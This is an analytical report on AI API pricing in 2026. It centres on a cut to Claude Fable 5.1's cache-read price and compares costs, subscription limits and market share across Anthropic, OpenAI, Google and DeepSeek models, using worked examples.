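Fable 5.1 often generated more tokens than Fable 5, especially at high effort. On the API, the lower cache-read price could save customers more than the extra tokens cost them. On a subscription plan, the cut could offset the extra tokens only if Anthropic also counted cache reads less heavily against the usage limits, and Anthropic doesn't publish how it counts them.

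A rough idea of how much depends on this comes from paddo's logs, where an average turn cost $0.42 with Fable 5 and $0.26 with Fable 5.1 ($0.45 at the old cache-read price). Suppose the plan weighs all other tokens in proportion to their API prices:

| How the plan counts a Fable 5.1 cache read | Turns per allowance, compared with Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| At the new API price | About 60% more |
| At Fable 5's API price | About 7% fewer |
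| Not at all, with either model | About 30% fewer |

The last row assumes that cache reads don't count toward the allowance, so only output and newly processed text use it up. The Fable 5.1 turns had about 40% more of those, measured by cost.

In all of these cases, the loss is far less than the two thirds or more that the Reddit user estimated. Even if a plan counted only output, the 1.7-fold increase that Artificial Analysis measured at max effort would leave about 60% of the former working time. A larger drop would also need another cause, such as more subagents, more turns per job or a heavier weighting for the new model.

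Anthropic's help pages contain only hints about how much re-read text counts toward a subscriber's usage limits. *Models, usage, and limits in Claude Code* mentions that later turns benefit from the cheaper cache-read rate, but that sentence is about cost in dollars, and subscribers don't pay per turn. The same page advises people to clear the conversation between tasks to make their usage last, and Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* says that the length of chats affects how fast a subscriber reaches a limit. This suggests that re-read text counts at least a little, but the evidence is weak because a long conversation also takes more processing each time its cache expires.

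### What Anthropic changed afterwards

Anthropic kept the half-of-the-week rule, but in October it began giving Max and Team customers monthly API credits. *Claude突然白送500刀* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives the amounts as $100 or $200 for the two Max tiers and up to $500, shared among members, for a Team. The credits pay for use at API prices, so the lower cache-read price applies. At Fable 5.2's prices, $100 covers about 40 of the fifty-turn jobs. Subscribers can spend the credits on software built on the API or on other tools that accept an API key, but not in interactive Claude Code sessions, where many subscribers would reach their limits.

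At the end of October, Anthropic renamed the $200 tier Ultra and removed its five-hour limit for verified accounts. Weekly limits stayed the same, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers*. A verified Ultra subscriber running eight busy subagents therefore no longer has to stop after a few minutes, but can reach the weekly limit sooner.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 Startangebote* describes temporary extras that subscribers received when Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. Max and Ultra subscribers got one to three resets, depending on how long they had been paying. A reset gives back the part of the weekly limit used on Fable, so someone who has used 50% on Fable and 30% on other models goes back to 30% used. Pro subscribers got one reset and a week in which their plan included Fable.

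Apart from those offers, the current version of Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* applies the September rules to Fable 5.2. Subscribers get Fable 5.2's lower prices through credits, as they did with the September cut.

### Token-billed work that gains little

Paying by the token wasn't enough to get a noticeable saving. Customers whose requests don't repeat much text had little to gain. The following jobs are invented, but the prices are the real ones:

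| Job | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question of 300 tokens, answered in 500 | $0.028 | $0.028 | None |
| The same question with 2,000 tokens of cached instructions | $0.030 | $0.0285 | 5% |
| A 10,000-token report from a 1,000-token brief, rewritten once | $1.14 | $1.14 | Under 0.1% |
| Ten questions about a 100,000-token manual, one a day | $10.15 | $10.15 | None |
| The same ten questions within a few minutes | $2.30 | $1.63 | 29% |

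A single short question has nothing to read from the cache. A company that answers thousands of such questions can cache the instructions they share, but output still makes up most of the bill (2.5 of the 3 cents in the second row).

For the report, the customer pays $1.00 for 20,000 tokens of output across the two versions. The first draft becomes input for the second request, but as a cache write, so only the 1,000-token brief is a cache read. A writer who asks for many small corrections in quick succession would save more, because the model re-reads the whole report from the cache for each correction and adds little output.

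The manual is the clearest example of how the same text can cost very different amounts. For someone who asks one question a day, the cache has always expired, so the model processes the manual from scratch each time. Turning caching off would save that person 25 cents a day, the amount added by a five-minute cache write that is never read. Collecting the questions and asking them together saves the most. With Fable 5, this already cut the bill by more than three quarters, far more than the price cut did.

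Customers save little on long inputs that they send only once. Suppose a law firm has Fable 5.1 summarise thousands of different contracts, each 20,000 tokens long, with the same 1,000 tokens of instructions. Each contract costs about 23 cents to summarise, and the price cut lowers that by less than a tenth of a cent because only the instructions are read from the cache.

Some customers in security and biology also saved less from the cut because Fable's safeguards pass many of their requests to an Opus model. According to KNTS's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 with stronger coding and lower cache costs*, Anthropic doesn't charge Fable rates for those requests. Before September, every kind of token in them was therefore cheaper than on Fable. After the cut, input and output were still cheaper on the Opus models, but cache reads cost more than on Fable 5.1.

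Fable 5.2's lower input and output prices, introduced in November, reduced the cost of most of these jobs more than the cache-read cut did. At those prices, the report and its rewrite cost 91 cents for the same number of tokens.

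## How Fable's prices compare with those of rival models

For three weeks in September 2026, cache reads cost less with Fable 5.1, Anthropic's most expensive model, than with Opus 5, the model below it. Reading a million cached tokens cost $0.25 with Fable 5.1 and $0.50 with Opus 5, although every other kind of token cost twice as much with Fable 5.1. A customer with a long-running agent could therefore pay less by using Fable 5.1.

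### Fable 5.1 and Opus 5

| Price per million tokens | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 compared with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute cache write | $12.50 | $6.25 | $6.25 more |
| Output | $50.00 | $25.00 | $25.00 more |
| Cache read | $0.25 | $0.50 | $0.25 less |

Suppose both models use the same tokens for a job: r tokens of cache reads, w of cache writes and o of output. Fable 5.1 is cheaper if the saving on reads is larger than the extra cost of writes and output:

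$$0.25\,r > 6.25\,w + 25\,o, \quad\text{or}\quad r > 25\,w + 100\,o$$

Each token written to the cache needs 25 tokens of cache reads to make up for it, and each output token needs 100. (With one-hour writes, the 25 becomes 40.)

Most jobs don't reach that point. The fifty-turn agent described earlier would have needed 4.8 million tokens of cache reads, and it had 2.7 million. Longer versions of the same job did get there:

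| Turns | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $3.10 | $2.58 |
| 100 | $6.92 | $6.93 |
| 200 | $17.36 | $21.26 |
| 650 | $110.77 | $178.53 |

Each turn of this agent adds 1,500 tokens to the cache and generates 500, so any turn that re-read more than 87,500 tokens cost less on Fable 5.1 than on Opus 5. That was true from turn 48, but the earlier turns had cost more on Fable 5.1, and its total didn't catch up with Opus 5's until turn 100. Starting a 200-turn job on Opus 5 and switching at turn 48 cost $17.93, slightly more than using Fable 5.1 throughout, because the customer had to write the whole conversation to Fable's cache.

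All of Opus 5's token prices were exactly half of Fable 5's, so at equal token counts, Fable 5.1 was cheaper than Opus 5 only if the September cut took more than half off a customer's Fable 5 bill. Anthropic's estimated savings of 25% and 45% are both below that, as is the 43% in paddo's logs, so Opus 5 was still cheaper for all of those workloads.

The Pegatron developer, whose bill was mostly cache reads, is an exception. That work cost $8,785 at prices identical to Opus 5's, and the same tokens would have cost about $6,170 with Fable 5.1.

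### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its top model, on 3 September, two days after Fable 5.1 and at the same headline prices of $10 and $50. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists cached input at $1.00 and cache writes at $12.50, so the whole price list matched the one Anthropic had just replaced. A short question cost the same with either model if it used the same number of tokens. The fifty-turn job cost $5.16 with GPT-6 Astra and $3.10 with Fable 5.1.

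The difference was larger for long conversations. If a prompt had more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubled its input and cache prices and raised its output price by half for the entire request. Re-reading a conversation just under that threshold cost about 27 cents, and one just over it about 54 cents. With Fable 5.1, both cost about 7 cents.

The 200-turn agent passes the limit on turn 170. The higher rates add about $10 over the last 31 turns, bringing the total to $52.61, three times the $17.36 the job cost with Fable 5.1.

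Some business customers get better terms. Under token-based enterprise agreements, OpenAI doesn't apply the long-prompt rates when people sign in to Codex with a ChatGPT account, and Codex doesn't charge for cache writes. If those customers pay the ordinary input price for new text, the 200-turn job costs them about $41.70, still more than twice the Fable 5.1 price, because they pay the same $1.00 rate for cached text.

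### Price changes from July to December

GPT-6 Astra was released during a series of price changes. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists these changes with their dates, up to the end of September. The table adds DeepSeek's September model and the two top models released in November.

| Date | Model | Input | Output | Cache read | Cache-read multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
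| 24 July | Opus 5 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $0.50 | 0.1 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 | 0.1 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol (promotion) | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.40 | 0.1 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $0.25 | 0.025 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.00 | 0.1 |
| 10 September | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (off-peak) | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.003 | 0.02 |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 | 0.05 |
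| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 | 0.1 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | 0.1 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 | 0.05 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.20 | 0.025 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.40 | 0.05 |

At the end of July, OpenAI cut the prices of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small, cheap line, by 80%, from $1.00 for input, $6.00 for output and $0.10 for cached input. The percentage cut was larger than Anthropic's cut to cache reads five weeks later, and it applied to every kind of token. In August, Anthropic cancelled a planned price increase for its own cheaper line, Sonnet 5, and made the introductory prices of $2 for input and $10 for output permanent.

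#### Two releases on 22 September

Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 performed at the level of Fable 5.1 and cost around 40% less to run than Opus 5 (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*).

That 40% is consistent with the price list. Input and output became 20% cheaper and cache reads 60% cheaper, so a customer using the same tokens saved between 20% and 60%. The fifty-turn agent's bill fell 41%, from $2.58 to $1.52. Woolf puts the reduction at 40% to 60%, which is realistic for agents but too high for customers whose prompts rarely repeat.

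Fable 5.1 could cost less than the previous Opus on some jobs, but Opus 5.5 was cheaper than Fable 5.1 on jobs of any length, for equal token counts. Opus 5.5's cache reads cost $0.20, compared with $0.25 for Fable 5.1, and its other prices were less than half of Fable's.

GPT-6 Sol cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, even at the older model's promotional prices. A week later, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the same input and output prices but half the cached-input price. This was the same kind of cut that Anthropic had made with Fable 5.1, but smaller, and it lowered the cost of the fifty-turn job from $1.03 to $0.76.

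#### Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Anthropic cut every token price by 20% with Fable 5.2, so every customer saved 20% on the same tokens. The fifty-turn agent now costs 52% less than it did in August, when Fable 5 was still the current model. A customer who never reads from the cache pays 20% less than in August, and all of that saving came in November.

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same cache-read price, but everything else costs twice as much with Fable. The percentage gap narrows as a job gets longer but never closes. Opus 5.5 is 39% cheaper for the fifty-turn job and 26% cheaper for the 200-turn one ($10.30, compared with $13.89). Cache reads still cost $0.50 on Opus 5, so for customers who have stayed on it, Fable 5.2 becomes cheaper after 43 turns if both models use the same number of tokens.

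OpenAI also lowered the price of its top line in November. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 for input and $40 for output, the same as Fable 5.2, and its cached input costs $0.40 instead of $1.00. The older GPT-6 Astra stayed at its launch prices, so customers have to change models to benefit. Fable's cache-read price is now half that of GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas in September it was a quarter of OpenAI's price.

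### How low cache-read multipliers spread

In August, cache reads cost a tenth of the input price for Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and the GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic now charges a twentieth of the input price for cache reads with Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet 5.5 has the same input and output prices as Sonnet 5, and only the cache-read price changed, from $0.20 to $0.10.

OpenAI lowered its cache-read price to a twentieth of the input price with GPT-6.1 Sol. Google charges the same fraction for its Gemini 4 models but a tenth for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. Cache reads still cost a tenth of the input price for the smallest models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, though that is only one cent per million tokens.

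Anthropic was the first of these three companies to price cached input for a top model below a tenth of the price of new input, but DeepSeek had done so months earlier. In late April, DeepSeek cut its cached-input price to a tenth of the previous level, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75%* (2026). By the summer, its flagship V4-Pro cost 3 yuan per million tokens of new input and 0.025 yuan for cached input, a multiplier of about 0.008.

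DeepSeek then raised its prices. From mid-August, V4-Pro cost 9 yuan for new input, 27 yuan for output and 0.3 yuan for cached input during peak hours, and half as much at other times, according to Caixin Global's *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%* (2026). The 1,100% increase applies only to cached input. The cost of the fifty-turn job rose by less, from about 0.50 yuan to 2.34 yuan at peak times, a little under five times as much, because cached input had been a small part of the old bill.

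The increase lasted about a month. DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash on 10 September. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) gives its off-peak prices per million tokens as $0.15 for new input, $0.60 for output and $0.003 for cached input. Two days earlier, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* had listed the previous Flash model at $0.22, $0.66 and $0.007. The price of new input fell by 32%, output by 9% and cached input by 57%. As with Fable 5.1, the largest percentage cut was on the tokens that agents use most.

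DeepSeek announced in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* that it would route V4-Pro requests to the new model, at that model's lower prices, from 14 September until V4.1-Pro launched.

A model with a low price for new tokens doesn't always have a low multiplier, and Chinese models aren't always cheap. In July, Moonshot AI's flagship Kimi K3 cost $3.00 for input, $15.00 for output and $0.30 for cached input, according to Kimi. Its multiplier was 0.1, and its prices were higher than those OpenAI now charges for GPT-6.2 Sol.

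#### Charges for writing to the cache

While cache reads have become cheaper, more providers have started to charge extra for cache writes. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for 30 minutes and 2.5 times to store it for 12 hours. Google plans to charge 1.25 times the input price for cache writes on some Gemini 4 models from 12 January 2027. Kimi's *Model Pricing* now lists separate charges for five-minute and one-hour writes, the same two lifetimes Anthropic offers.

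The difference in cache lifetimes matters to anyone who takes breaks. Suppose a developer with a 100,000-token conversation returns after 20 minutes. With a 30-minute write on GPT-6.2 Astra, the text is still in the cache and costs 4 cents to read. With a five-minute write on Fable 5.2, it has expired and costs $1.00 to write again. Fable's lower cache-read price saves 2 cents on each normal turn, so it takes 48 turns to recover the extra 96 cents.

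The developer can avoid most of this by reading Fable's cache every four minutes during the break, which cuts the cost from a dollar to about 10 cents. People who haven't set this up may benefit less from Fable's cache-read price than the list suggests.

### Prices in December 2026

These are the current standard prices per million tokens. The last column gives the cost of the fifty-turn job, including any charge for cache writes, if every model used the same number of tokens.

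| Model | Input | Output | Cache read | Fifty-turn job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.20 | $2.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 | $1.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 | $0.76 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.40 | $3.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 | $0.76 |
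| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 | $1.42 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $15.00 | $0.15 | $1.07 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 | $0.075 | $0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, peak | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.006 | $0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.003 | $0.04 |

The Claude, GPT and Gemini prices come from the companies' own price lists, and the DeepSeek prices come from Franzen's report at the model's launch.

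Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol have the same three prices, as do Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Opus 5.5 matches Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon except for a ten-cent difference in the last column, which comes entirely from Anthropic's charge for cache writes. Fable 5.2 stands out because its cache reads cost the same as those of models with half its input and output prices.

Until 30 November, Google Cloud returned half of customers' spending on Carbon and Argon as credits, so the fifty-turn job effectively cost 71 cents. That effective cost doubled on 1 December, although the list price did not change.

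Prompt length can also change the order. Once a prompt to Haiku 5.5 passes 100,000 tokens, Anthropic charges five times as much for the whole request, including text read from the cache. The agent in the worked example would reach that length on turn 55. Google charges more for prompts over 200,000 tokens on the older Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its standard prices for the Gemini 4 models don't rise with prompt length.

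Customers who can wait usually pay less. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all take 50% off batch requests, and Moonshot AI takes 40% off. OpenAI also takes 30% off some background requests if it has up to two hours to complete them, and 40% off if it has up to eight. DeepSeek charges less for requests sent off-peak. Its peak hours follow the working day in Beijing from Monday to Friday, so weekends are mostly off-peak, as are office hours in the continental United States.

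### When models use different numbers of tokens

The last column of the table assumes that every model would use the same number of tokens for the job, which is unlikely, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic estimates that a token of English is about four characters, and Kimi estimates three to four, so the same document could take up to a third more tokens with one model than with another.

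The number of tokens a model uses can affect the cost of a task far more than differences in price. In the Cognition coding test described earlier, Fable 5.1 cost $2.68 per task. The same tokens would have cost $2.50 at Opus 5's prices, but Opus 5 used more tokens and cost $3.51.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, telling reporters that "pricing tokens doesn't make any sense," according to CloudZero. He argued that buyers should look at the price of a completed task. That argument suited OpenAI, because Astra cost two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the Cognition test supports it.

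The fifty-turn figures show how much token use would have to differ to change which model costs more. Opus 5.5 could use 64% more of every kind of token than Fable 5.2 before it cost as much, and Gemini 4 Carbon could use 75% more. GPT-6.2 Astra would have to use 18% fewer to match Fable 5.2. Differences of that size are common. For example, Fable 5.1's token use in Artificial Analysis's max-effort tests was 64% higher than Fable 5's, measured at constant prices. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would have to use 33 times as many tokens as Fable 5.2 to cost the same at peak times, so token use alone is very unlikely to make it the more expensive model.

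The cost of a successful task also depends on how often the model succeeds, however. If Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 use the same tokens per attempt, Fable is cheaper per successful task only when it succeeds more than 1.64 times as often. Anthropic has published scores for both models on a range of benchmarks. On FrontierCode 2.0, a newer version of Cognition's coding benchmark, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, a ratio of 1.08, so Opus would be cheaper per success. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of knowledge work, they scored 41.3% and 21.3%, a ratio of 1.94, so Fable would be cheaper.

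## Why Anthropic cut this price, and what the cut did to competition

The only reason Anthropic has given for the September cut is that customers had complained about the price of Fable 5. It hasn't explained why it cut the price of cache reads by 75% and left its other prices unchanged. Outsiders can only infer that from the state of the market, Anthropic's costs, and how much different customers saved.

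### Cheaper models were taking the work

In the spring, Anthropic seemed to have no need to lower prices. In May, The Information published *Anthropic Flexes Pricing Power as Its Customers Willingly Eat the Cost*. But by 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) had reported that an early Anthropic investor said companies were starting to realize how much they spent on Claude, and that a consultant had a client who accidentally spent half a billion dollars on it in one month.

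Anthropic then released Fable 5 at twice the price of Opus 4.8. Ramp, a payments firm, can see what tens of thousands of American businesses spend on each model. In its July figures, which Willison reproduced, Fable 5 had 8.0% of spending and Opus 4.8 had 28.0%. Willison describes these as shares of spending on Anthropic's models, but the ten Claude models listed add up to only 63%, so the total probably includes other companies' models or spending that Ramp couldn't assign to a model. Fable 5 had about 13% of the spending on the ten listed models.

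Since Opus 4.8 tokens cost half as much as Fable 5 tokens, businesses probably used about seven times as many of them. The writer Drew Breunig, whom Willison quotes, called Fable incredible but said Opus was good enough for most code, so people started to think about which model to use for which work.

Data retention, as well as price, held Fable 5 back. Anthropic stored customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days by default. The software company Retool never used the model because almost all its contracts require immediate deletion, according to 赵's *AI“世纪IPO之战”*, a Chinese article based on *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Fable 5.1 came with new data-storage options as well as cheaper cache reads, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

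OpenAI was also catching up. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose 35% in the first part of the third quarter, to more than $40 billion, according to *Financial Times* figures that Willison cites. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) described the same shift in Ramp's data a week before Anthropic's cut. The Chinese article also has figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. They show that Anthropic's share of spending by about 120,000 businesses that used both Anthropic and OpenAI fell from three quarters at the start of the year to about half in September.

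By the end of August, Anthropic had good reason to lower Fable's price. The pressure came from cheaper models, including Anthropic's own. A customer who moved from Fable 5 to Opus still paid Anthropic, but only half as much per token. Fable's closest competitor at the top of the market, GPT-6 Astra, didn't force the cut. It came out two days later, at Fable's old prices.

#### Woolf's explanation

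In an October analysis, Woolf sees "a clear tit-for-tat" between Anthropic and OpenAI and argues that models have become close to a commodity. Developers can try a different model by changing a setting in their agent software, and many companies sell acceptable substitutes, so no provider has much protection against a cheaper rival.

The customers in the Chinese article fit that description. Retool's chief executive, David Hsu, estimates that OpenAI's models cost it about 20% less than Anthropic's, and says that Retool looks for the cheapest model because that raises its income. Woolf also points to an OpenAI chart showing that, without its 80% price cut, the small GPT-5.6 Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek's V4-Pro. This is decent evidence that open-weight models pushed down the price of small models, but it is weaker evidence about Fable's price, since customers who need a top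 model have fewer substitutes.

The dates fit a loose rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI better than a series of direct responses. OpenAI didn't match the new cache-read price when it launched Astra, and took four weeks to lower its own multiplier on any model. The two companies' launches on 22 September were too close together for either to have planned its release as a response to the other, although either could have changed a price at the last minute.

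Woolf also overestimates how much Anthropic's cut saved customers. Woolf estimates that cache reads make up 96% to 99% of the cost of coding agents, and concludes that Fable 5.1 cost 70% to 75% less to use. A cache-read share that high is realistic for tokens but not for cost. In the fifty-turn job described earlier, cache reads were 96% of the tokens but 53% of the Fable 5 bill. For most customers, the September cut was therefore a much smaller move in the price war than Woolf suggests.

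### Whether serving had become cheaper

When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks later, it said the model needed less compute than Opus 5 and that it was passing the savings on to customers. OpenAI credited its own price cuts that day to "improvements in caching and inference", according to Nolan's September article in *Fortune*. Anthropic made no such claim for Fable 5.1. Companies like to advertise efficiency, so its silence is weak evidence that lower costs weren't the main reason. The evidence is weak because a company may not want customers to know how much it earns on stored text.

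The efficiency gains a company reports don't always explain the size of its price cuts. In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten and optimised the code that runs OpenAI's models, which helped reduce serving costs by 20%. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% at the same time. A 20% saving can't cover an 80% price cut, so OpenAI must have found other savings, accepted a lower margin, or both.

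If Anthropic cut the Fable 5.1 price because its costs fell, the saving was probably specific to stored text. Faster chips or better code would also have made input and output cheaper to serve, and Anthropic didn't lower those prices. A smaller cache per token or better storage could explain the saving. But the old price may just have been high. The Llama figures discussed earlier would support a multiplier below Fable 5's one tenth, and if Claude is at all similar, Anthropic could have afforded the lower price in June.

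Anthropic's overall computing costs were rising. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic relied on about $5 billion of computing capacity under short-term commitments in the third quarter. The company says such capacity costs much more than its multi-year deals. A provider that is short of processors gains when customers reuse stored text. However, Fable 5's discount already made caching worthwhile for almost anyone who could use it, so another price cut could free only a little capacity.

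### Lower bills for the heaviest users

Economists call it price discrimination when a seller earns different markups over cost from different customers. A seller can do this without knowing who its customers are, by publishing one price list and letting them sort themselves by what they buy.

The cache-read cut had that effect. Anthropic could have given up about the same revenue by taking 25% off every Fable price, but the savings would have gone to different people:

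| Customer | Cut to cache reads only | 25% off every price |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions, nothing cached | None | 25% |
| Typical workload | 25% | 25% |
| Highly agentic workload | 45% | 25% |

Agent users were the customers whose loss would have hurt Anthropic most. Ramp finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), an article in SaaStr, a publication for software companies, reports that the median firm in that top 1% spent $9,568 per employee on AI in September, compared with $15.70 for the median firm overall. It also cites Anthropic figures showing that Claude Enterprise users who didn't use Claude Code spent an average of less than $75 a month, while the top 5% of those who did spent roughly 20 times as much.

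A business that pays $15.70 per employee has little reason to compare providers, but a company with 100 employees in the top group pays almost a million dollars a month and has a strong reason to. A seller that wants to keep heavy spenders without losing income from light ones would cut the price of something that mostly heavy spenders buy.

But a price difference is discrimination only if a difference in cost doesn't explain it. If re-reading a stored token costs Anthropic about a fortieth as much as processing a new one, Anthropic was overcharging agent users for Fable 5, and the cut made prices fairer. Nobody outside the company can settle this without knowing its costs. Anthropic has never described the cut as a way to charge different customers different prices. If it did want to keep other users at the full price, it gave that up after ten weeks, when it lowered every price by 20% with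 Fable 5.2.

### Whether cheap cache reads keep customers from leaving

A customer who changes models in the middle of a job has to pay to store the conversation again. Cheaper cache reads make this switching cost harder to recover.

Suppose a developer considers moving an agent's 200,000-token conversation from Fable to GPT-6 Sol. Writing the conversation to Sol's cache costs 50 cents. As in the earlier examples, the agent adds 1,500 tokens per turn, 500 of them output. At Fable 5's prices, each later turn would be about 20 cents cheaper on Sol, so the move would pay for itself after two more turns. At Fable 5.1's prices, each later turn is only 4.5 cents cheaper, so the move would take ten more turns to pay for itself.

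That only matters until the job ends, because the next conversation starts with an empty cache on every model. A company can finish today's work on Fable and start tomorrow's on Sol without paying anything extra.

Cheap cache reads gave customers a reason to let conversations grow instead of summarising them, which could make switching models more expensive. A company that moved such an agent to GPT-6 Astra would pay three times as much for the 200-turn job. But it could go back to summarising, which would cut the Astra bill from about $53 to $23, so this habit doesn't do much to lock customers in either.

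Spending data suggest that customers switch providers. In *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026), Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, says that their spending is "not particularly sticky" and that billions of dollars can shift between providers when a new model comes out. Reevo, a start-up that makes AI sales software, was moving work from Anthropic to OpenAI partly to depend less on one supplier. Its chief executive, David Zhu, admitted that this preference could change again.

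Fable 5.1's data-storage options may do more to keep customers than its cache-read price does. Forkast argues that by offering them for free, Anthropic makes it hard for banks and other regulated companies to leave. This is a commentator's inference, and a simpler explanation is that the options removed an obstacle to using Fable. Companies like Retool had stayed away because Anthropic would retain their data, and the options let customers avoid that.

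Pressure from cheaper models is the best-supported motive for the cut, because Anthropic mentioned complaints about price and the spending data show why it had to respond. The low cost of stored text and the size of agent users' bills help explain why it cut the price of cache reads in particular. There is little evidence that it chose them to lock customers in.

### How much usage had to grow

When a price cut lowers the average bill by a fraction c, revenue stays the same only if usage grows by

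$$\frac{1}{1-c}-1$$

A customer with a saving of 25%, Anthropic's typical figure, would have to use a third more to spend as much as before the cut. A customer doing highly agentic work, with a saving of 45%, would have to use 82% more. One like the Pegatron developer, with an implied saving of 65%, would have to use almost three times as much.

Those figures keep revenue level, but not profit, because extra usage also costs money to serve. Suppose Anthropic spent $40 (an invented figure) to serve usage that it billed at $100 on Fable 5, leaving $60. After a 25% cut, the same usage brings in $75 and leaves $35, so usage has to grow by 71% to get back to $60. After a 45% cut, the same usage leaves $15, so usage has to quadruple. If serving costs also fell, usage would need to grow less.

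The source of the growth also matters, because work that customers move from OpenAI is all new revenue for Anthropic, while work they move from Opus 5 mostly replaces revenue it already had. Anthropic earned 52 cents more from Fable 5.1 than from Opus 5 on the fifty-turn job, but $3.90 less on the 200-turn job.

### Market share after the cut

In mid-September, about two weeks after the cut, Ramp's customers spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since December 2025, according to Kharazian. By the end of the week, Anthropic was narrowly ahead again. The cut didn't stop OpenAI from catching up, but Anthropic might have lost more without it, since Astra had just come out.

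Anthropic's position soon looked much better. According to SaaStr, the company had 60.5% of businesses' token spending on Ramp in the week ending 23 October. Opus 5.5 had come out in the meantime, so Fable 5.1 can't account for all of the improvement and may account for very little of it.

A single week is also poor evidence of a lasting change in market share. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that from September to October, spending on tokens grew by 0.5% for Anthropic and 2.1% for OpenAI. If Anthropic had gone from about half of the market to 60% and stayed there, spending on its tokens should have grown much faster than spending on OpenAI's.

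The share of businesses that pay each company at all changed only slightly:

| Share of businesses on Ramp | September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Paid Anthropic | 43.8% | 44.8% |
| Paid OpenAI | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| Paid any AI provider | 55.9% | 56.8% |

Ramp's customers are disproportionately start-ups and technology companies, which probably try new models sooner than most businesses. Ramp also combines Fable with Opus, Sol and Astra in its October figures, so Fable's share of spending is unknown. Together the four lines took 69.5% of spending, up from 67.7% in September, so customers as a group weren't abandoning expensive models for small ones.

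OpenAI also competed through private discounts. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s Margin, OpenAI’s Opportunity*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI gave discounts to the coding company Replit, the training company DataCamp and an American bank. According to the same report, the software company Rippling had moved its coding work from Anthropic to OpenAI. Private discounts can cancel out a rival's lower list price, so the effect of a published cut is harder to judge.

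More competitors were also arriving. The share of Ramp businesses that paid SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rose by 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3%. Kharazian expects SpaceXAI to put further pressure on Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices.

### Anthropic's revenue and margin

Anthropic published its third-quarter results on 2 November, in an amended prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives the main figures:

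| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

According to the prospectus, price reductions in new model versions, together with contractual discounts, lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. That figure covers every model, and Fable 5.1 was on sale for only the last month of the later quarter.

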